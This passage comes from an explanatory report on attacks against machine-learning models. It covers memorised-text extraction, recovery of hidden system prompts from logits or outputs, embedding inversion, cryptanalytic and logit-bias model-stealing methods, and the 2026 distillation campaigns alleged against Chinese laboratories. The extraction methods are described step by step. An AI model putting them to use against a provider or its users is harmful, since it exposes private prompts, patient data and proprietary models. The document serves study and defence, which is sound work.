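GPT-4.1 also wrote a long continuation of *A Game of Thrones*. The characters fought the same monsters in the same forest as in the book, but no passage met the standard for extraction. Ahmed and colleagues saw the same thing with every model and book. The models produced thousands of words that followed the plots and used the names but did not copy the text. A reader who half remembered the book could easily mistake this for the original.

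Suppose a customer gives a hospital's model the start of a discharge letter, and the model continues with chest pain, a normal scan and a prescription for aspirin. This could be a real patient's letter, but thousands of discharge letters contain the same details. Without the original, the customer can't tell whether the model has reproduced private data.

A longer match is less likely to be luck. Cooper and colleagues checked whether a model might produce 50 tokens of a book by chance, using books published in 2025, which Llama 3.1 could not have seen. They tried about 62,000 passages from one novel. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, even the most likely passage had a probability of about 1 in 10 quadrillion.

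The model may have learned the passage somewhere else, though, as with copied news articles. Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce four short parts of Coates's book. These were well-known quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

The facts people most want to keep private are short. "HIV positive" is only a few tokens long, far below the 50 that researchers usually require to count text as memorised, and a model may infer it correctly from the rest of the record without having memorised anything. To tell memorisation from inference, the hospital would have to compare the model's confidence with that of a model that wasn't trained on the record, as in membership inference. The patient may not care about the difference, because a correct inference about someone can do harm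 even if it didn't come from their record, as with the warfarin model in the previous section.

Failing to extract a text doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised it. Chatbots tend to respond to a passage instead of continuing it, so the standard extraction test often recovers nothing even when the model has memorised the text.

### Hidden prompts

Many products built on a language model start every conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the customer doesn't see. The prompt may have taken months of work, and competitors might want a copy. User prompts, the text people type in, can also be private. Someone may see an answer without its prompt, for example when a colleague forwards only the answer.

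The simplest attack is to ask the model for its instructions. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which simple requests revealed the system prompts of deployed models. But a provider can watch for such requests, and they don't help someone who has only the model's answer. Prompt inversion is the attempt to work out the prompt from ordinary outputs.

The first method used the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token, which depend on all the text before it, including text the user can't see. Suppose the hospital's system prompt says never to recommend a certain antibiotic. The answer may not mention the drug, but the drug's name will have a lower probability than usual wherever the model might have named one. The visible answer contains only one token at each point, while the full list of probabilities contains tens of thousands of numbers, each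 slightly affected by the hidden text.

In *Language Model Inversion*, John Morris and others used more than two million example instructions to train a second model to recover a prompt from the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next token. Few services return the full list of probabilities, but an attacker can reconstruct it through repeated queries. Suhail and colleagues point out that the number of queries needed grows with the size of the vocabulary.

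Murtaza Nazir and others improved on this in 2025 by combining the probabilities from several steps of the answer. A single step may reveal little about the prompt, since a model could begin its answer to almost any request with "Certainly". Later probabilities depend on other parts of the prompt, so each step can add information that earlier steps lacked.

Using several full lists would be unwieldy, but they contain a lot of redundancy. The model computes its logits by multiplying a much shorter list of internal numbers, h, by a fixed matrix W:

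logits = W × h

Llama 2 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, but h has only 4,096 numbers, so the attacker can compress each list to about an eighth of its size without losing information. Suhail and colleagues report that the method recovered substantially more prompts exactly.

Other attacks need only the text of the answer. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model that can turn prompts into answers must already contain much of what is needed to recover prompts from answers. Feeding the answer back to the model and asking for the prompt works badly, so their attack, Inv²A, first uses a small trained network, the encoder, to convert the answer into the kind of numbers the target model uses internally. The target model then turns these numbers into a prompt.

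The encoder is trained in two stages. It first learns to give similar representations to different answers to the same prompt, and different representations to answers to other prompts, which removes variation that comes only from random sampling. It then trains on answers paired with their known prompts, while the target model stays fixed. When the attacker has several answers produced under the same system prompt, the encoder processes each separately and joins the results.

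Ye and colleagues tested the attack on Llama 2 7B Chat. For user prompts, they used 500 test prompts from each of eight instruction collections. For system prompts, they used 500 synthetic examples and gave the attacker eight answers for each. The table shows the share of prompts that each method recovered exactly. Ye and colleagues reran the other methods themselves, and the originals may have done better under other conditions.

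| Method | What it uses | User prompts | System prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit2text (Morris and others) | Next-token probabilities | 0.05% | 0% |
| Output2prompt, an earlier text-only attack | Text | 3.99% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, shown four examples | Text | 4.28% | 0% |
| Inv²A | Text and the target's parameters | 10.43% | 0.40% |

The last figure is two prompts out of 500. System prompts are long and set out many requirements, so an exact match is a very demanding test, and a competitor would probably be content with an accurate paraphrase. Inv²A did much better by that standard. GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a judge, scored Inv²A's reconstructed system prompts at 94.2 and Output2prompt's at 79.2.

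The attack also needs the target model's parameters, which rules out many commercial models, although some companies publish the parameters of models they also run as a service. It works less well on conversations unlike those its encoder was trained on. On one such set, it recovered between 0.8% and 6.3% of prompts exactly when tested against four other models.

Suhail and colleagues reconstruct prompts without using the target model's parameters. Their method, previous-token prediction, trains a new language model to predict the previous token in a text rather than the next one. The attacker has the target generate a piece of text starting from each token in its vocabulary, reverses the order of the tokens, and trains the new model on the result. After further training on 400 real prompts and their answers, the new model takes a single answer, reversed, and continues it back into the prompt.

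The paper tests the attack on 100 short prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with GPT models. For a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, it reports an "exact match" of 64.8%. This probably measures something looser than the share of prompts recovered in full, because the average token overlap (F1) is only 63.6%. Every prompt recovered in full should count as 100% in that average, so the share of full recoveries can't be higher than 63.6%.

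The comparison with Output2prompt is still informative because the paper scored both methods the same way. Previous-token prediction was far better at recovering the exact words (64.8% against 25.4%) but slightly worse at recovering the meaning. Its score for exact words fell to 17% on answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, which divides text into tokens differently. The researchers acknowledge that querying the target with its entire vocabulary takes many requests. A chat service also may not let customers generate text from a bare token.

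No method can recover information that the answer doesn't contain. Ye and colleagues give the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both produce "2". Suhail and colleagues accept this limit and look for any prompt that would lead to a similar answer, whether or not it is the original. Such a prompt is useful to someone who wants to copy what a product does, but it can mislead someone trying to find out what a particular person asked, because it may be convincing and still be wrong.

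### The text behind embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text inside a model, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. If the hospital wanted staff to search its notes by meaning, it would store an embedding of each note. People can't read these numbers, so the hospital might be tempted to protect them less carefully than the notes.

In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and others showed that this would be a mistake. Their method, vec2text, works by repeated correction:

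1. A trained model looks at the stolen embedding and writes a first guess at the text.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the same embedding model that the hospital used.
3. A second trained model compares the two embeddings and rewrites the guess to bring them closer together.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops improving.

Suppose a note says that a patient stopped taking lithium in March, and the first guess is that a patient stopped taking medication in spring. The meanings are close, so the embeddings are too, but the second model can use the remaining difference to work out how to revise the guess. An attacker working from a chatbot's answer has a much weaker check, because two very different prompts can produce the same answer, while two different texts are much less likely to have almost identical embeddings.

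The attacker needs the embeddings and a way to run the embedding model on new text. To obtain the embeddings, the attacker usually has to get into the hospital's database or be the company that hosts it. Running the model is often easy, since many embedding models are public or available as a paid service.

The lists of numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a prompt can reveal even more. Giorgos Nikolaou and others argued in 2025 that different prompts always lead to different internal values, and introduced a method, SipIt, that recovers the exact prompt from them. Ordinary customers never see these values, but some systems split a large model across several computers with different owners, and each computer passes its internal values to the next. Ye and colleagues designed their attack partly for the owner of the last computer, who can see the answer but not the prompt.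 The attack recovered about one user prompt in ten exactly. The owner of a computer in the middle of the chain could in principle recover every prompt if they also had the parameters of the earlier layers.

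## How can a model be copied through its query interface?

A customer who wants the hospital's model rather than its patients' data can try to calculate the model's parameters from its answers or train a new model on those answers. Calculation can produce an almost perfect copy, but so far it works only on very small networks or on a single layer of a large one. Training works on models of any size, but the copy makes different mistakes from the original.

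### What counts as a copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes several goals of model stealing. The most ambitious is to recover the exact parameters, which is impossible for many networks. If someone doubles all the weights going into a neuron and halves those coming out, the network usually behaves exactly as before, so an attacker can't tell the two versions apart by querying them. The most an attacker can hope for is a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same output as the original for every input.

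A less demanding goal is high fidelity, meaning that the copy usually gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. The easiest goal is equal task accuracy, where the copy only has to be right as often as the original. A copy can be as accurate as the original and still often give different answers. For example, if the hospital's model and a copy are each correct for 90% of patients but wrong for different patients, they agree on only 80%.

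A competitor who wants to sell diagnoses needs an accurate copy, preferably without the hospital model's errors. Someone preparing another attack needs fidelity, meaning that the copy's outputs match the original's. Membership inference, for example, depends on the original's confidence score for a particular record, so a copy with different scores is a poor substitute.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that no method can efficiently produce a functionally equivalent copy of every network. Even a small network can work like a combination lock, with an output of zero unless several inputs have the right values. If the combination involves ten pixels with 256 possible values each, an attacker might need about 10²⁴ queries to find it. Practical attacks have to assume that the target has no such hidden combination.

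### Solving for the parameters

For the simplest models, exact recovery is school algebra. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, demonstrated this with logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the total to a probability. With two inputs, the formula is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

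The attacker can undo the conversion by calculating log(p/(1−p)), as in LiRA, which leaves w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the weights and bias. A model with d inputs has d weights and one bias, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for them.

Suppose the hospital sells a model that estimates the risk of pneumonia from whether a patient has a fever (x₁) and low blood oxygen (x₂), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Three queries reveal everything:

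| Fever | Low oxygen | Probability returned | log(p/(1−p)) | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.9% | −2 | b = −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 26.9% | −1 | w₁ = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 62.2% | 0.5 | w₂ = 2.5 |

The attacker can now predict the answer for a patient with both symptoms without querying the service. The total is −2 + 1 + 2.5 = 1.5, which converts to a probability of 82%. The queries have to be different enough to give new equations. If the service rounds its probabilities, the recovered weights will be slightly off.

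Tramèr and colleagues attacked two commercial services, BigML and Amazon, and also found a way to trace the branches of decision trees. When a service returned only labels, they had no equations to solve, so they trained a new model instead, which worked less well. Networks with hidden layers are also harder to copy. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) reports that the equation-solving attack needed 54,100 queries on average for a network with 20 hidden neurons. It adds that companies may adjust their models daily, which would soon make even a perfect copy out of date.

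### Finding the bends in a network

Attacks on larger networks exploit a common component called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron with a ReLU is "on" when its total is positive and "off" otherwise. As the input changes, the network's output changes in a straight line until a neuron switches on or off, which bends the line.

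If a single neuron contributes 3 × ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 4) to the output, and the attacker keeps x₂ at 0 while raising x₁ from 0, the output stays flat until x₁ reaches 2, then rises by 6 per unit. At the bend, the slope changes by 6 in the direction of x₁ and by 3 in the direction of x₂, so the two weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. The position of the bend gives the bias, because with weights of 2 and 1, the input to the ReLU is zero at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0 only if the bias is −4. The attacker can't tell whether the real weights are 4 and 2, with a bias of −8 and a multiplier of 1.5, but that network would behave identically.

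In a real network, other neurons contribute their own slopes, so the output is rarely flat on either side of a bend. The attacker can see that a neuron has switched, but not on which side of the bend it is active. This is called the sign problem. Jagielski and colleagues solved it for networks with one hidden layer. Their attack moves along a random line through the input space, finds the bends, works out the weights and signs, then solves for the final layer with ordinary equations. It needs the model's logits to 64-bit precision, which is far more precision than most services would return.

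In deeper networks, an attacker can work through the layers in order. The first layer distorts the bends caused by the second, so they look irregular from the outside. Once the attacker knows the first layer and can calculate its outputs, the bends become regular. Any errors carry over into the next layer.

Cryptographers have done much of the work on copying neural networks through queries since Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov published *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). Like a ReLU network, a block cipher alternates linear and non-linear steps and hides a secret in them. Cipher designers make sure that even a tiny change to the input disturbs the non-linear steps, but a small enough change to a ReLU network's input usually switches no neurons on or off, which lets an attacker measure the slope of the output.

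### When the service returns only labels

Without scores, the attacker can't measure slopes but can still find the decision boundary, where the label changes. They start with two inputs that get different labels and repeatedly halve the distance between them. The boundary is flat except where it bends because a neuron switches on or off. Each bend reveals part of one neuron's weights, and enough bends from the same neuron reveal all of them, apart from the sign.

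In 2025, Carlini and others presented a label-only attack and argued that the work it requires grows only polynomially with the size of the network, rather than exponentially. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) disputed this in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* Some neurons in deep layers are on for almost every input, and an attacker who never sees a neuron switch can't find its bend. The attacker can't ignore these neurons either, because their outputs affect every later layer. For some neurons, the number of queries needed to see a switch grew exponentially with depth. Ito, Miura and Todo instead infer such a neuron's effect from bends in the next layer. The resulting copy matches the original whenever the neuron is on, which is nearly always.

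The sign problem was also a serious obstacle. The 2025 attack followed the boundary in both directions from a bend to see which side affected later layers sooner. This took 100 to 1,000 bends per neuron, and the researchers had tested it on trained networks only with access to the networks' internal values. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) presents a method that needs no further queries. When a neuron is on, its weights influence the direction of the boundary. The attacker therefore compares the neuron's weights with the boundary's direction on each side of many bends, and takes the side where the two tend to be more closely aligned as the one where the neuron is on.

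With 50 bends per neuron, this gave the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons in a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, compared with 337 for the older method. That test supplied all the other information without errors, an advantage a real attacker wouldn't have. *Normal Alignment* (2026), published the same month, also improves on the older method.

Ito and colleagues then ran the whole attack on much smaller trained networks, using only labels. They believe they are the first to do this with deep networks trained on data.

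| Training images | Hidden layers (16 neurons each) | Queries | Same label as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 6 | 106 billion | 99.9% |
| Items of clothing | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100% |
| Items of clothing | 6 | 106 billion | 99.7% |

These networks have only about 14,000 parameters. At 1,000 queries a second, copying one of the smaller ones would take two months, and one of the larger ones more than three years. The last column shows agreement on random noise, so it may not carry over to real pictures. The researchers also assumed that the attacker knows the network's layout and can submit any numbers as input, and that the network calculates with high precision and has only fully connected layers.

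Other researchers are trying to relax these assumptions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses the assumption that the attacker knows the network's architecture. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) covers convolutional networks, the usual design for images. It reports that labels are enough to extract those that summarise neighbouring values by averaging them, but that attacks on those that take the maximum still need the raw outputs. These attacks are not close to being a practical threat to a commercial model. A competitor could train a network with 14,000 parameters from scratch for far less than several billion queries would cost.

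### The last layer of a language model

Bend-finding attacks don't transfer to large language models, for reasons listed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). The input is text, so an attacker can't change it by tiny amounts. The networks are far larger, often don't use ReLUs, and contain components that the attacks can't handle. The services also return numbers with limited precision. The paper's attack therefore starts from the output end of the model and recovers its last layer.

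As the previous section explained, a language model computes its logits by multiplying a short list of internal numbers, h, by a fixed matrix W. The length of h is called the model's width. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of 2, and an attacker collects the logits for three prompts:

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −1 |
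| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 3 | −1 | −4 |

The third column is the second minus the first. A fourth prompt would also give some combination of the first two columns, as would a thousandth. In general, if Q is the table of logits and H is the table of hidden vectors that produced them, then

Q = W × H

The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a combination of the others. Since W has only two columns, the rank of Q can't exceed 2, however many prompts the attacker tries. It will be exactly 2 if the prompts are varied enough and neither column of W is a multiple of the other. By computing the rank, the attacker learns the width, which many companies keep secret.

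The same table nearly gives away W. In this example, the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and the first two prompts produced the hidden vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1). The first two columns of the table are therefore W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix made from those vectors. The attacker has W up to an invertible transformation, meaning that one unknown but reversible matrix separates their version from the real one. No number of further queries will identify that matrix, which can be called G, because

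(W × G) × (G⁻¹ × h) = W × h

A model with the altered W, and hidden vectors altered to match, would produce the same logits for every prompt. Most models rescale h to a fixed length before the last step, and Carlini and colleagues showed that this narrows the uncertainty about W to a rotation or reflection. They had no efficient way to use this in practice.

Rounding errors in real logits prevent any column from being an exact combination of the others, so the attacker uses singular value decomposition, which splits the table into independent directions and measures how much each one contributes. For Pythia 1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, the contributions drop sharply after almost exactly 2,048 directions. The estimated width was within 1 of the true value for five of six open models. For the sixth, the smallest GPT-2 model, the attack found 757 instead of 768. The researchers traced the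 difference to the model, which effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

No commercial service that the researchers knew of returned all the logits. Several, however, returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a "logit bias" to chosen tokens, to encourage or ban particular words. A large enough bias brought any token into the top five. Softmax shifts every logit in a query by the same amount to produce log-probabilities, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, bias included. By using one token as a reference, an attacker could learn the logits of four others relative to it per query. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one complete set of logits took about 25,000 queries.

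With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

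OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers didn't recover W for the three models with estimated costs. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta discovered the same weakness independently and described it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000. The contributions dropped off between 4,600 and 4,650, but they guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted outputs would have inflated the count. They also suggested that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, since most known models of that width do. Both steps are plausible, but they rely on OpenAI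 having followed common practice, especially the second.

Finlayson and colleagues also found a way to recover later sets of probabilities with fewer queries. Once an attacker has enough columns, a few logits determine all the others. In the toy example, if a new prompt gives A and B logits of 5 each, its column must be twice the first plus the second, so C is 10 and D and E are 5. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimate that this reduces the number of queries needed for a full set of probabilities from 25,000 to about 800. That would also help attacks that use full probabilities, such as the prompt inversion method of Morris and others.

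Finlayson and colleagues think the leak does more good than harm. The set of logits a model can produce works like a signature that changes when the developer retrains the last layer. Customers could use it to check whether a provider had quietly replaced a model or was selling another developer's open model as its own. They also argue that knowing the width wouldn't help a competitor build a better model.

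The attack recovers only one layer of the model. For Llama 65B, with a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 8,192, that layer has about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total. An attacker couldn't run this layer alone as a language model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences and no obvious way to recover the layer below.

Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that the obstacle is more fundamental than a missing technique. In a toy model whose inputs varied in only 8 of 64 dimensions, 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in one matrix of the layer below could take other values without changing any output, so no query could reveal them. This is a good argument against recovering the exact parameters, but a weaker one against copying the model, because a thief doesn't need parameters that never affect the output. Khilar also acknowledges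 that nobody has proved that recovery is impossible in general for realistic models.

### Training a copy on the answers

The realistic way to make a working copy of a large model is to train another model on its answers. The attacker doesn't need to know how the original is built. Probabilities are more useful than labels for this training, because an answer such as "70% pneumonia, 25% bronchitis" also shows which diagnoses the original can't easily distinguish.

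Jagielski and colleagues tried to copy an image classifier that its developers had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They trained their copies on the 1.3 million pictures in ImageNet, using the classifier's answers in place of ImageNet's labels. The original had the right answer among its top five guesses 97.2% of the time, and the best copy did 94.3% of the time. The same network trained on ImageNet's own labels reached 93.7%, so using the classifier's answers added only 0.6 percentage points. Most of the copy's ability came from having a large collection of suitable pictures and a good training method. The classifier's answers would help more if the attacker had no labels.

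A second experiment measured how many queries an attacker needs. It compared ordinary training on the stolen answers with MixMatch, a method that also learns from pictures the attacker hasn't sent to the model. The table shows each copy's accuracy.

| Queries | House numbers, ordinary | House numbers, MixMatch | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 79.3% | 95.8% | 53.4% | 88.0% |
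| 1,000 | 89.5% | 96.9% | 73.5% | 90.6% |
| 4,000 | 94.3% | 97.1% | 86.5% | 93.3% |

The original models scored 97.4% on house numbers and 95.8% on CIFAR-10. Training with MixMatch on 250 queries produced a better copy than ordinary training on 4,000. But the attacker had all of the original model's training images, without their labels, which few real attackers would have. A competing hospital with thousands of its own X-rays comes closest.

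Trained copies are much worse at reproducing the original's mistakes. On a set of clothing pictures, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the original's training data and every detail of the training procedure. The copies agreed with the original on only 93.4% of new pictures, because training involves random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Fixing those choices raised agreement only to 93.7%, because graphics processors also introduce small variations. Agreement on random noise was 60%. The copies that Ito and colleagues calculated from bends agreed with their originals on over 98% of random inputs, though the networks and the type of noise were different.

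An attacker can sometimes copy a model without having data similar to its training data. In *Knockoff Nets* (2019), Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz copied image classifiers by querying them with pictures unrelated to the classifiers' tasks. Krishna and others then copied language models based on BERT, an early Google model, and found that even random sequences of words could work as queries. Those models did narrow tasks, such as judging whether a review was positive. Copying a general-purpose assistant is harder, because no set of questions covers everything it can do.

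### Skill or style

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether open models of up to 13 billion parameters could match ChatGPT after training on different amounts of its output. Human raters thought the imitation models' answers were competitive with ChatGPT's. On targeted tests, however, the training closed little or none of the gap between the original open models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that were well represented in the training examples. The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its factual accuracy. Starting from a stronger open model improved them more than training on more of ChatGPT's answers.

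Copying worked better in later work with reasoning models. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained an open 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems and a Google model's worked reasoning for each. This raised its score on a difficult mathematics competition from 27% to 50%. Training on all 59,000 examples collected gave little further improvement, so the choice of examples mattered more than the number.

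This is a gain in skill, since a model can't solve competition problems through style alone. But 1,000 examples can't teach much mathematics. The open model probably already knew most of what it needed, and the examples probably taught it to work through a problem at length before answering. If so, the two studies are compatible, because copying can help a capable model use what it knows but is an inefficient way to give it new knowledge.

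The hospital's model would be easier to copy than a general assistant, because it does one kind of task and a competitor could cover most of that task with realistic cases. If the competitor started with a model that already knew a good deal of medicine, it might need relatively few answers from the hospital's model. A starting model without that knowledge could end up writing convincing notes with the wrong diagnosis.

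## What have the distillation campaigns against commercial models shown?

In 2026, American AI companies accused Chinese rivals of unauthorised distillation, saying the rivals had collected well over 100 million answers from American models to train competing ones. The companies make a good case that rivals are trying to copy their models on a very large scale. The evidence that this has greatly improved the rivals' models is much weaker, and outsiders can't check most of the underlying data.

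### From one accused laboratory to seven

The year's first disclosures came on 12 February, when OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives committee on competition with China. It accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. In further extracts published by The News International, a Pakistani newspaper, OpenAI said that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions through intermediaries that hid where requests came from, and that employees had written software to collect answers automatically.

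On the same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026), in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Google's Gemini models reveal their full reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the campaign in real time and reduced the risk. It didn't name a culprit, but attributed such attempts in general to companies and researchers around the world.

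Anthropic published much larger numbers eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It counted over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

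On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also accused foreign companies, mainly Chinese ones, of organised campaigns to distil American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In June, Anthropic wrote to Congress about a fourth laboratory, Alibaba.

Anthropic's most detailed account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), names seven Chinese laboratories and gives figures for five. The figures cover different periods, so the last column of this table gives a daily average. For Alibaba and Moonshot, the average assumes that the count covers all 92 days from May to July.

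| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. Anthropic accused the other two laboratories, SenseTime and MiniMax, of obtaining other people's conversations with Claude, but gave no totals for them.

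The figure for Alibaba, 151 million exchanges, is more than five times the one in the June letter. Hindustan Times, in *How China is threatening US national security through AI theft*, gives the earlier count as about 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, through nearly 25,000 accounts. The two periods overlap by about five weeks, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice. Both figures can be right if the campaign grew. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges fell in the overlap, Alibaba would have had to average at least about 2.2 million a day from 6 June to the end of July to reach 151 million. Anthropic says that traffic peaked at nearly 3 million a day. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later linked more of the spring traffic to Alibaba.

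The account numbers are harder to compare, because in September Anthropic described two main pools of accounts but gave a size only for the first, which had nearly 5,000. Either the second pool was much larger, or the accounts in the June letter were counted differently.

Also in September, three American agencies made their own accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named five of the seven laboratories Anthropic had named, all but Xiaomi and SenseTime, and added StepFun. They also went further than the companies had, calling distillation the core of the laboratories' strategy and saying that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

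### What the laboratories wanted

Training a model on another model's final answers teaches it little about how to reach them. If the hospital's model answers "pneumonia", a competitor learns one diagnosis, but if it also explains which symptoms it weighed and why it ruled out heart failure, the competitor can train a model to work through cases in the same way. As the previous section described, 1,000 worked solutions were enough to improve a capable model's mathematics considerably. Google and Anthropic usually show customers only a summary of their models' reasoning, and much of the effort in these campaigns went into obtaining the full reasoning.

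Records of agent sessions are useful for a similar reason. When a model fixes a bug, the record includes the files it opened, the commands it ran, the errors it got and how it corrected them. A model trained on such records can learn to carry out long tasks, which is hard to learn from single questions and answers. Anthropic says that Alibaba concentrated on software engineering and other long tasks.

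The laboratories also wanted help with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training favours the attempts that score well. This requires many tasks and a reliable way to mark the attempts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, and Zhipu had it write tasks and filter training data. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that reinforcement learning is increasingly important for staying ahead, and that distillation lets a rival obtain the skills that reinforcement learning produces.

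Anthropic says that DeepSeek also asked Claude for uncontroversial alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents and party leaders. It suspects that DeepSeek used the alternatives to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

### Customers caught up in the copying

In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that distillation doesn't usually put ordinary users at risk, because it doesn't compromise the service's confidentiality or disrupt its operation. On that view, the main victim is the developer, as with the hospital in the first section. But if Anthropic's September account is accurate, many other people were affected too.

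Some laboratories paid for access to Claude through resellers, because Anthropic doesn't sell it in China. The resellers open thousands of accounts under false identities, and Anthropic says they also use stolen credit cards and access keys belonging to real businesses.

Some resellers of Claude access save their customers' prompts and Claude's replies, then sell the records to laboratories. SenseTime bought such records, according to Anthropic. MiniMax allegedly set up its own reseller through a shell company, offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that the purpose was to collect training data. That is plausible, but a company might also run such a service simply to make money.

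Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over one ten-day period and returned Claude's answers as if they came from its own Kimi model. DeepSeek allegedly relayed requests from selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi apparently answered its customers with its own model, but later replayed their sessions through Claude to produce training data.

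These requests contained whatever the customers had typed. Anthropic says they included surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, working passwords for a Russian government database, and the names and contact details of hundreds of Xiaomi users. Anthropic's investigators evidently saw this material, so the relay had already exposed it to a company the customers hadn't chosen.

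If the hospital had built its assistant on a supplier that secretly relayed requests, patients' details would have leaked through the supplier's software even if no model had memorised them. Testing the assistant's training data would not have revealed the leak. Memorisation could make the damage last, because if a laboratory trains a new model on the relayed sessions without removing names and passwords, the extraction attacks described earlier might recover them.

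### How strong is the evidence?

The companies have made a stronger case that someone was copying their models than that a particular laboratory was responsible. Tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one skill, are hard to explain as normal use. Anthropic attributed the requests to laboratories using network addresses, payment methods, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and that metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. These specific claims would be persuasive if outsiders could check them, but Anthropic hasn't published the records.

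Shared resellers make it harder to tell which laboratory the traffic came from. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An exchange through one of these accounts could belong to any of the three laboratories or to an unrelated customer, so each laboratory's total is probably less certain than the existence of the campaigns.

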